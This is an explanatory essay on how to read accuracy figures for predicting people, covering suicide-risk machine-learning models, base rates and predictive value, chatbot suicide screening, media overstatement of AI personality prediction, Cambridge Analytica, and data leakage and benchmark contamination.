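Real models perform about this well. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records, most of them health or register data rather than posts or messages. They counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, not self-reported attempts. The pooled AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, sensitivity from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and likelihood ratios from 6.5 to 9.9.

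Spittal and colleagues applied a hypothetical model with a ratio of 10 to several populations, so their results match the table above. The predictive value was 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that year. With base rates from the studies themselves, it was 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm.

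The two highest figures, the AUC of 0.93 and the sensitivity of 82%, come from case-control studies, in which researchers pick people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who didn't. Studies that followed a whole group of patients gave an AUC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 46% for the same outcome. Case-control studies can also make the predictive value look far too high, because the researchers choose the base rate. In one such study of 600 American children in emergency departments, 47% were cases, and 90% of the flagged children were cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2%, only about 18% of the flagged children would be cases.

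Small test sets for language models have the same problem. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a fine-tuned model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 others, so 73% of the calls it flagged were high-risk. On a helpline where 5% of calls were high-risk, about 25% of flagged calls would be.

Clinicians usually care about the next few days or weeks, which makes the problem worse because base rates are lower over shorter periods. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the studies achieved, a positive prediction would be correct 58% of the time for the year and 30% of the time for the four weeks.

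Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen people or decide who gets treatment, and are no better than older risk questionnaires. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

Earlier reviews were similarly pessimistic. In 2017, Franklin and colleagues examined 50 years of suicide prediction and found the models of limited value. In 2019, Belsher and colleagues linked poor predictions, even in high-risk groups, to how rare suicide is. Liu, Li and colleagues cite both reviews in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (2025) but call their own results promising. They pooled 42 studies of adolescents and found an AUC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts.

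These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. AUC and sensitivity don't depend on the base rate, so a model can do well on both and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Only five of the 42 studies tested a model on outside data, so the AUC of 0.84 may also overstate how well the models would perform on new patients.

### 95% accurate, and worse than flagging nobody

Accuracy is misleading when the outcome is rare. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (So and Yeo, 2026) used a national survey of 448,798 South Korean students, of whom 12,228, or 2.7%, said they had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. Its logistic regression was 95.3% accurate, which is lower than the 97.3% accuracy of a rule that flagged nobody.

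The model had a sensitivity of 32.2% and a specificity of 97.0%. Out of every 100,000 students, about 2,700 had attempted suicide. The model would flag about 3,800 students, of whom about 880 had made an attempt, a predictive value of 23%. A flagged student was more than eight times as likely as the average student to have attempted suicide. The model is still less accurate than a rule that flags nobody, because it adds about 2,900 false alarms and only 880 correct flags. But that rule misses every student who had made an attempt, so the comparison mainly shows that accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare outcome.

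More complicated methods made little difference. The best of them, boosted trees, had a predictive value of 27% and an accuracy of 96.0%, also below 97.3%. When So and Yeo lowered the cut-offs to find at least 70% of the students who had made an attempt, the predictive value fell to 10% or 11%.

These results are for attempts that had already happened. The strongest predictor was whether a student had felt hopeless for at least two weeks during the same 12 months, and some students may have felt hopeless only after the attempt. A model that had to predict next year's attempts from this year's answers would probably do worse.

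### When a weak prediction is still worth acting on

Whether a predictive value of 17% is useful depends on what happens to the people flagged. It is too low to justify detaining anyone in a hospital, but it could justify a phone call, since a person who didn't need one loses only a few minutes.

Net benefit, a measure from medical decision-making, puts this into numbers. Let B be the benefit of helping someone who would otherwise have the outcome, and C the cost of giving the same help to someone who wouldn't. Then

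net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × C/B.

The result is measured in people usefully helped, though researchers usually divide it by the number of people screened. The table shows this calculation for the earlier model, with one million people and a base rate of 2%.

| Cost of one unneeded intervention, relative to the benefit of a needed one | Help nobody | Help those flagged | Help everyone |
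|---|---|---|---|
| 1/99 | 0 | 9,505 | 10,101 |
| 1/19 | 0 | 7,421 | −31,579 |
| 1/4 | 0 | −2,250 | −225,000 |

Helping a person is worthwhile if their risk is above C/(B + C), which is 1%, 5% and 20% in the three rows. Flagged people have a risk of 17% and everyone else has a risk of 1.1%, so the model improves decisions only when the threshold is between 1.1% and 17%. If the threshold is higher, nobody should get help based on the model. If it is lower, everyone should get help and the model is unnecessary.

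Spittal and colleagues favor the last option for people treated in hospital for self-harm. They want every such patient to have their needs assessed and to receive treatment for risk factors that can change, along with proven aftercare. They object that flagging high-risk patients directs help to many who don't need it, while more than half of those who go on to harm themselves are classified as low-risk and may miss out on it.

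That is a good argument against withholding care from people the model doesn't flag, but a weaker one against using the model to decide whom to call first when staff can't call everyone. If a service could make only 59,000 calls to the million people above, calling the flagged ones would reach 10,000 people who would otherwise have the outcome, while calling people at random would reach 1,180. Spittal and colleagues themselves describe a simulation in which, at a specificity of 95%, follow-up contact could be cost-effective if sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioral therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled sensitivity in studies that followed whole groups was 45% to 46%. All of these calculations assume that the help works for the kind of people the model flags.

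### A high-risk tenth

In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast suicide attempts in the 30 days after treatment, a period short enough to act on. They followed 602 depressed patients in China, aged 15 to 24, of whom 30 (5.0%) attempted suicide. They trained a model on 70% of the patients and set a cut-off that put the top tenth by predicted risk in a high-risk group. Among the 181 patients held back for testing, 20% of the high-risk group attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest.

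The difference is large, but it depends on very few people. The test group included only nine attempts. Judging from the percentages, 3 of the 15 high-risk patients and 6 of the 166 others made one. If one fewer high-risk patient had made an attempt, that group's rate would have been 13% instead of 20%. The 95% confidence interval for 3 of 15 runs from about 4% to 48%, and Sun and colleagues' own interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 1.4 to 22.

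This might be good enough for deciding whom to phone the next day. Fifteen calls would reach three of the nine patients who went on to attempt suicide, and twelve who didn't. The researchers suggest that the model may be more useful for ruling out short-term risk, because over 90% of the patients it rated as lower-risk made no attempt. But 95% of all the patients made no attempt, and the share was little more than one percentage point higher among those rated lower-risk. Patients rated lower-risk also accounted for two thirds of the attempts in the test group.

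The paper also confuses sensitivity with predictive value. It says that 42.9% of the top tenth in the training data attempted suicide, but its own table of cut-offs lists 42.9% as the sensitivity, because 9 of the 21 attempts were in the top tenth. The predictive value was 21.4%, since 9 of the about 42 patients in the top tenth attempted suicide.

### Whether the percentages are right

A clinic that uses risks as thresholds needs them to be well calibrated, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that. A model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls, for example, will behave as if half the population were cases. If the base rates are known, one can correct its output:

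correct odds = model's odds × (true base odds / training base odds).

Suppose such a model gives someone an 80% risk, or odds of 4 to 1, and the true base rate is 2%. The corrected odds are 4 × (2/98), which is a risk of about 7.5%. The correction assumes that cases and non-cases in the new population each resemble their counterparts in the training data.

Calibration is hardest to check for the highest risk scores, which are used to make decisions but which few people receive. Sun and colleagues describe their model as well calibrated. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, about a third of the 5% base rate, and its largest error was 21.6 points.

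### Which group a person belongs to

Even correct percentages depend on the group a person is compared with. Hertel, Strahm and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning*, followed 255 patients at a German clinic for teenagers who harm themselves or take dangerous risks. Over two years, 38% attempted suicide. The models had AUCs of only 0.72 to 0.79, but 59% to 67% of the patients they flagged made an attempt.

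The high predictive value comes mostly from the clinic's base rate. A teenager who is a patient there has a 38% risk before the model is applied. A flag raises her risk to 67%, and no flag lowers it to 24%. The best model had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 82%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3, much weaker than the 10 in the earlier example. At the 2.7% base rate of the Korean students, the same model would have a predictive value of about 8%.

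Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and philosophers call the question of which one to use the reference class problem. Imagine a girl in the Korean survey who has top marks, has felt hopeless for weeks and rates her health as very poor. The share of students who reported an attempt was

- 2.7% among all students,
- 3.6% among girls,
- 2.5% among students with very high marks,
- 7.9% among students who had felt hopeless, and
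- 20% among students who rated their health as very unhealthy.

All five figures are correct, and she belongs to all five groups. Each added characteristic makes a group smaller and its rate less certain. She is the only member of the group that shares all her characteristics, which seems the natural one to use, so there are no other students from whom to estimate a rate.

A person's risk score depends on which characteristics the model uses and how it combines them, and both can differ between models. The two algorithms that Sun and colleagues combined had similar AUCs in the test group (0.83 and 0.81), but shared only 10 of their 25 most important predictors. Two models that rank a population about equally well can therefore give the same patient quite different risks, and their AUCs don't show which estimate to trust for that patient.

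### What "a 20% risk" can mean

If a well-calibrated model gives a girl a 20% risk of attempting suicide within a year, about 20 of every 100 people with her score will make an attempt in that time. Her outcome can't show whether the 20% estimate was right, because it is compatible with her making an attempt or not.

The figure also doesn't show how risk is spread among the 100 people. Each might have a one-in-five chance of making an attempt, or 20 might be certain to make one and the other 80 certain not to, with nothing in the data to distinguish them. The difference doesn't affect whether to help the girl today, but it does affect whether to find out more. A long conversation with a psychiatrist could distinguish the 20 from the 80 in the second case, while in the first everyone has the same risk.

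A risk is also incomplete without the time period it covers. A 20% risk over 30 days is far more alarming than a 20% risk over a year, and simple division can't convert one to the other because risk can be uneven over time. For example, about a third of the people who harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital do so in the first four weeks.

Finally, the figure describes people who received the usual care at the time researchers collected the data. Sun and colleagues' patients were all in treatment, so the 20% risk doesn't apply to an untreated person with the same symptoms. It also doesn't apply to a treated patient whose clinic provides extra help because of the score.

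### Screening chatbot users

Companies that run chatbots now screen conversations for signs of suicide risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warns that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare, and that finding a useful share of them means tolerating some false positives. It doesn't report the sensitivity or precision of its detection.

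The maker of a smaller chatbot has published such rates. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, studied the company's mental health support chatbot, Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how software had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language model that the company uses to audit conversations had flagged all six and five others. Its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%.

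These are good results at a base rate of 1%, although six cases are too few to establish the sensitivity (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%). Suppose a detector with the same rates screened one million ChatGPT users, each with one conversation a week, at OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%. It would find all 1,500 users with explicit indicators and flag about 8,400 others, so 15% of flags would be correct. Within the confidence interval for specificity alone, the share of correct flags could range from about 7% to 33%.

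Most users have more than one conversation, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, someone with ten harmless conversations a week would have an 8% chance of setting off at least one. If all million users had ten, about 80,000 of them would be wrongly flagged every week, and fewer than 2% of the flagged users would be true cases. But the same people probably set off false alarms repeatedly, for example while writing a crime novel, so the number of wrongly flagged users would be lower.

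A flag in these examples is correct if the conversation contains suicidal content, whether or not the user goes on to attempt suicide. The published rates can't be used to estimate how many users do.

As with phone calls, how much false alarms matter depends on the response. Anthropic runs a small classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide, a banner with helpline details appears. A novelist who triggers a false alarm sees an irrelevant banner. By the reasoning behind net benefit, even a predictive value of 2% could justify showing the banner.

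A message to a friend or relative can do more harm, because it reveals something private and may frighten people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone to contact. If software detects a serious concern, trained staff review the conversation to reduce errors, aiming to do so within an hour. They then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which includes none of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through, but gives no error rates.

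Bayes' rule shows why a second stage of review helps. Suppose that 15% of the software's flags are correct, and that reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the predictive value from 15% to about 61%. But the reviewers would have to read about 9,900 conversations a week for every million users, and they would reject a tenth of the correct flags. The gain would be smaller if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes as the software, which is likely when both see only the conversation.

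Reports suggest both problems occur. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has too few reviewers to keep up with the disturbing messages. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report of failures in similar alerts for parents of teenage users.

Calling the police is the most serious response. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government in a letter that it had banned the account but had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The user killed eight people about eight months later, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's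 Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that OpenAI has since changed its threshold and would now refer a similar case.

A lower threshold will catch some cases that the old one missed, but mass killings are far rarer than suicidal thoughts. Suppose that one user in 10 million is planning a mass killing, and that a system refers every such user to the police, along with 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Among 100 million users, it would refer 10 people who were planning an attack and about 10,000 who were not. The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the old threshold could miss a killer. To judge the new one, the public would also need to know how many other accounts OpenAI had banned over similar content, and how many of those users never harmed anyone.

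## How claims go beyond the evidence

Most exaggerated claims about predicting people begin with a real study. Someone reporting the results leaves out the baseline, describes a result about averages as if it were about individuals, or adds a comparison that nobody tested. Journalists introduce some of these errors, but others are already in the press release or the paper.

### Accuracy without a baseline

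Desmarais reported in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that a model could detect ChatGPT users' personality traits with up to 61% accuracy. The article covers the chat-history study by Cögendez and colleagues but doesn't mention that the model chose among three classes, or how often guessing would be right. If the classes were equally common, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and 61% would be a strong result. If 58% of people were in the middle of the three classes, always choosing that class would be almost as accurate as the model.

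The words "up to" are also a problem, because the researchers tested five traits on several kinds of chat, and the best of many results is partly luck. If a study ran 50 separate tests on 100 people each, and the true accuracy was 50% every time, chance would give the results a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the highest would typically be about 61%.

RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) states that a chat history is enough for "an accurate psychological profile". The abstract of the study it covers claims only that the models beat random guessing "in multiple cases".

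The size of a relative improvement also depends on the baseline. Ye and colleagues write that Chiron, their model for predicting individual answers, is up to 28.4% more accurate than leading general models, but that is the gain over the weakest of three competitors. The gain over the strongest was 21%, and in the four domains left out of Chiron's prediction training it was only about 6%. The last figure is the best guide to how Chiron would do on a questionnaire it had never seen.

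### Averages for 600 people

In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* ran under a headline claiming that ChatGPT was "now predicting human thoughts". The study, by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy in the journal *iScience*, tested a much narrower kind of prediction. GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual (the DSM-5) and one on an astrology textbook, then estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale before anyone had answered.

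GPT-4's estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. GPT-4 also estimated how strongly answers to different questions would correlate with each other, and those estimates correlated with the real values at 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

GPT-4 had no information about any of the 600 people, so its prediction was the same for all of them. Suppose it predicts an average of 3.9 for "finds it easy to trust people" and 2.2 for "often suspects others' motives", and both are exactly right. It has predicted that people tend to agree with the more flattering statement, but not which of the 600 are suspicious. TechRadar's summary calls the correlations "accuracy", so readers could think that GPT-4 got 71% or 85% of the answers right.

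GPT-4 predicted averages best for the astrology questionnaire, although that questionnaire's questions were less consistent with one another as measures of personality. Predicting average answers well is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire measures anything about individuals, a point TechRadar reports the researchers also made. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* that even to simulate a group, a model must match the spread of real answers and the relations between traits as well as the averages.

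The first paragraph of the publisher's press release included the qualification "population-level" before "responses". Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses* reproduces that release. A wire story in Columbia Gorge News opens with nearly the same sentence but omits "population-level", and mentions the population only much further down. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists* kept the phrase, but its headline was a question about whether AI is clairvoyant.

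### A comparison nobody made

The University of Michigan announced in a press release that AI models can judge people's personality, behavior and everyday moods "as or even more accurately than those closest to you". But Wright and colleagues never asked friends or family for ratings, as the university acknowledges later in the same release.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to ask each participant's partner or a close friend to fill in the same questionnaire, then compare their answers with the model's. For daily emotions, the partner or friend would also need to read the participant's diaries, because otherwise the model would have an account of the day that they lacked.

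### The "death calculator"

Life2vec is a Danish model that estimates who is at higher risk of dying within four years. According to Communications of the ACM's *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?*, one newspaper credited it with "eerily exact accuracy". Sune Lehmann, who led the research, spent much of a planned holiday correcting what he called "a loop of sensationalist garbage". He also said he had chosen to predict death because it would get people's attention.

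The magazine gives an accuracy of 78.8% and compares the model with other statistical methods, but not with simply predicting that everyone will live. That prediction would be more accurate in the general population, because well over 95% of middle-aged Danes survive any four-year period. The 78.8% figure makes sense only if the test group had a much higher share of deaths, or if the figure is an average of sensitivity and specificity. In either case, a person with a high risk score may well live for decades.

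### Posts that are easy to label

Programs that detect suicidal posts have some of the highest accuracies in this field. *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models* (Woldegiorgis, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies with accuracies from 88% to 99%, and a study that turned Reddit posts into images before classifying them, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

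These programs classify posts, and the labels used to test them also describe posts. For their own test, Woldegiorgis and colleagues collected 5,428 Amharic posts from Facebook and Telegram. An expert used broad suicidal keywords to label 1,987 of them as suicidal. The best model was 83.3% accurate, compared with 63.4% for calling every post non-suicidal. A model can match many such labels by finding the same keywords. The task is even easier if the suicidal posts come from a support forum and the rest from elsewhere, because the model only has to recognize the forum.

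Descriptions of this research often present findings about posts as findings about people. Woldegiorgis and colleagues write that one Twitter classifier was good at "detecting high-risk patients", and that another study produced a reliable model for "determining the probability of suicide in certain tweets". But a label on a tweet doesn't show that its author is a patient or later attempted suicide.

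High accuracy is also less impressive in everyday text, because few posts are about suicide. Only 0.44% of the labelled phone entries from at-risk teenagers described earlier mentioned suicide, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 99.56% accurate.

### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a group of companies that used personal data to target political advertising. SCL's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans."

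The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating in 2017 and seized 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) suggested that the figure of 5,000 data points per person may have been an exaggeration. It had no complete list of SCL's data, but it found evidence of several datasets from September 2015. Some had a stated number of data points per person, and an American who appeared in all of those would have had about 4,100. Of these, 3,000 came from one file that covered only 100 million people, so anyone not in it would have had at most about 1,100.

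The personality scores came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge.

1. About 300,000 Facebook users worldwide used his app, which included a personality quiz. The app collected their Likes and also data on their friends, unless the friends' privacy settings prevented it.
2. Kogan modelled the relation between Likes and personality, then estimated the traits of both the users and their friends.
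3. His company matched these people to SCL's records by name, date of birth and location. This eventually covered about 30 million American voters.
4. SCL used the combined data to predict party support and other characteristics, and to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertisements.

SCL's method was broadly the same as the regressions on Likes described earlier. The ICO found that SCL mostly used free, widely available software, and saw no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success with people in their training data, but the ICO thought their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about the company's public claims.

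The ICO did not publish an accuracy figure, but earlier research allows a rough estimate. The 2013 study of Likes reached a correlation of 0.43 for its best-predicted trait. Suppose SCL did equally well, and the trait correlated at 0.20 with people's response to an advertisement. If Likes predicted the response only through the trait, SCL's score would correlate with the response at about 0.09, which ranks 53% of pairs of people correctly. SCL also had voter files and consumer data, so the personality scores were useful only if they improved on predictions from those sources. The ICO's letter contains no such comparison.

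Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that the advertising works. An unpersuasive advertisement won't change a vote even if it is targeted with a perfect personality score, while a crude list of likely supporters might help a campaign a good deal. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to see either targeted or ordinary advertisements, then compare how they voted. The ICO had no such experiment. It suspected that some of Kogan's data, or scores derived from them, were used in the 2016 US presidential campaign, but it could not determine which data, if any, went into a specific part of a campaign. This evidence doesn't establish whether the company's advertising had any effect, let alone whether it swung the election.

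Readers have overstated the letter's findings in both directions. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) presents the letter as clearing the company. The ICO found that SCL had not worked on the Brexit referendum, beyond some early enquiries about data from the party UKIP, but it also described poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the company had kept trading. Lucas (2020), a former member of Parliament, objected to such readings in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, but wrote that the ICO had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Donald Trump's election. The ICO had only said it suspected this.

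### Leakage

SCL's models did better on people in their training data than they probably would have on new people. To measure how well a model predicts new people, researchers test it on people held back from training. This test is unreliable if there is leakage, meaning that the model gets information, in training or in its input, that it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes eight types of leakage and, drawing on reviews from 17 fields, counts 329 affected papers, including 53 of the 100 in a neuropsychiatry review.

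One common error is to choose predictors before setting aside people for testing. Suppose researchers have data on 100 people and 10,000 words, and none of the words has any real connection with depression. By chance, the word most closely related to depression in this group will still have a correlation of about 0.4, as high as many published results for personality. If the researchers pick the best words using all 100 people and only then set some people aside for testing, those words will seem to predict depression in the test group too. Picking the words using only the training group prevents this.

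Leakage can also occur when the same person is in both the training and test data. In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) say a model from the company OMGene predicts strategic choices "with high fidelity". On questions that mostly had five options, it was right 48% of the time when given people's Big Five scores and 62% when given 20 traits. But some answers were much more common than others. With the Big Five, its balanced accuracy, which counts every answer option equally, was only 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for guessing.

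The researchers held back a quarter of the scenarios for testing, rather than a quarter of the people. If the same people answered scenarios in both parts, the model could learn someone's habits in training and recognize her in the test by her trait profile. More traits would make this easier because fewer people would share a profile. If each trait had five levels, five traits would allow 3,125 profiles, not many more than the 2,500 participants the study planned for, and twenty traits would allow about 95 trillion. Some of the rise from 48% to 62% may therefore come from recognizing participants. That could help predict the next choice of someone whose past choices are in the training data, but not a stranger's choices.

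A person's text can also contain the label the model is supposed to predict. *Less but Better* (2025) uses a popular dataset from PersonalityCafe, a forum where people discuss their personality types. The researchers removed words that directly matched the labels, but users can still reveal their type by describing their test results or naming famous people who share it. About 77% of the users are introverts, so a model that always guessed "introvert" would be about 77% accurate on that trait.

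Leakage can make a whole field look more advanced than it is. Many researchers believed complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found that every paper claiming this failed to reproduce because of leakage, and that the complex models were not substantively better than decades-old regressions. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to fill in a standard sheet with the details needed to detect each type of leakage.

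### Tests that a model may have seen

Leakage is harder to rule out with language models because their training data include much of the public web, and few developers publish exactly what they used. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) identifies several ways test questions get into such data. Some tests consist of material already online, some quizzes copy questions from tests, and blogs and papers quote questions as examples. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

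Estimates of this contamination depend heavily on the method. For MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) puts it at 13.8% from web searches and 72.5% from probing models for signs of memorization. Rewording the questions may not solve the problem. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data.

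Personality researchers often reuse the same few public datasets. 360info describes a test of ChatGPT-4 on a classic set of more than 2,400 student essays. If a model's training data included a file that listed each essay next to its author's personality scores, the model might reproduce some of those scores. Training on the essays alone would help much less.

Models can do poorly even on data they may have seen in training. *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, by Di Cursi and colleagues, tested models on a public set of about 2,470 essays. In one of the weakest results, Llama 3.1 put nearly every writer in the same class for neuroticism and was right about half the time, no better than chance.

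The safest test uses text that researchers have never put online, or that people wrote after the model's training ended. Forecasts need the same precaution, because a model asked to predict what a Reddit user did after 2014 may have been trained on that user's comments from 2016.

### Dismissing too much

Skeptics also go beyond the evidence when they cite an old model's failure as proof that current ones will fail. The chat-history study used a small model from 2019, and the essay test used GPT-4 and small open models. Neither can show what the strongest models of late 2026 would infer from the same text.

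A newer model won't necessarily predict better. Stronger models did much better in the 2023 test on Reddit comments, but they hardly improved the digital twins in the 19 new studies. Better models can infer more from the clues in a text, so they help little when the text contains few.

Another mistake is to treat a weak average as proof that nobody can be predicted. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 could infer little about people's personalities when it acted as an ordinary assistant, but when it steered the conversation toward personality, the correlation for the best-predicted trait reached 0.640. Someone who saw only the first result would underestimate what a chatbot can infer by asking questions.

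An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose 20% of users mention their religion in their chats, and a model identifies it correctly for 95% of them but only 50% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 59%, which sounds harmless, but the users who mentioned their religion have almost no privacy on that subject.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

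They also found that the harm differed between users, with models exposing people who matched their default assumptions and misjudging those who didn't. For example, if a model labels everyone who asks about programming as a man, and 70% of these users are men, its overall accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy is 100% for men and 0% for women.

### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

| Question | Why it matters |
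|---|---|
| How well would a simple rule do? | An accuracy of 61% is poor if 60% of people are in one class. |
| Is the prediction about individuals or an average? | A model can predict a group's average answers with no information about its members. |
| Where did the correct answers come from? | Matching a keyword-based label is easier than matching a diagnosis. |
| Did the outcome happen after the data ended? | If not, the model made an inference, not a forecast. |
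| Could the model have seen the test people or their answers? | It may have recognized or remembered them. |
| How common is the outcome where people will use the model? | If it is rare, most flags may be wrong. |
| Did the researchers test the comparison in the headline? | Results from different studies may not be comparable. |
| Which model did they test, and for whom did it work? | A newer model may do better, and an average can hide people who are easy to predict. |
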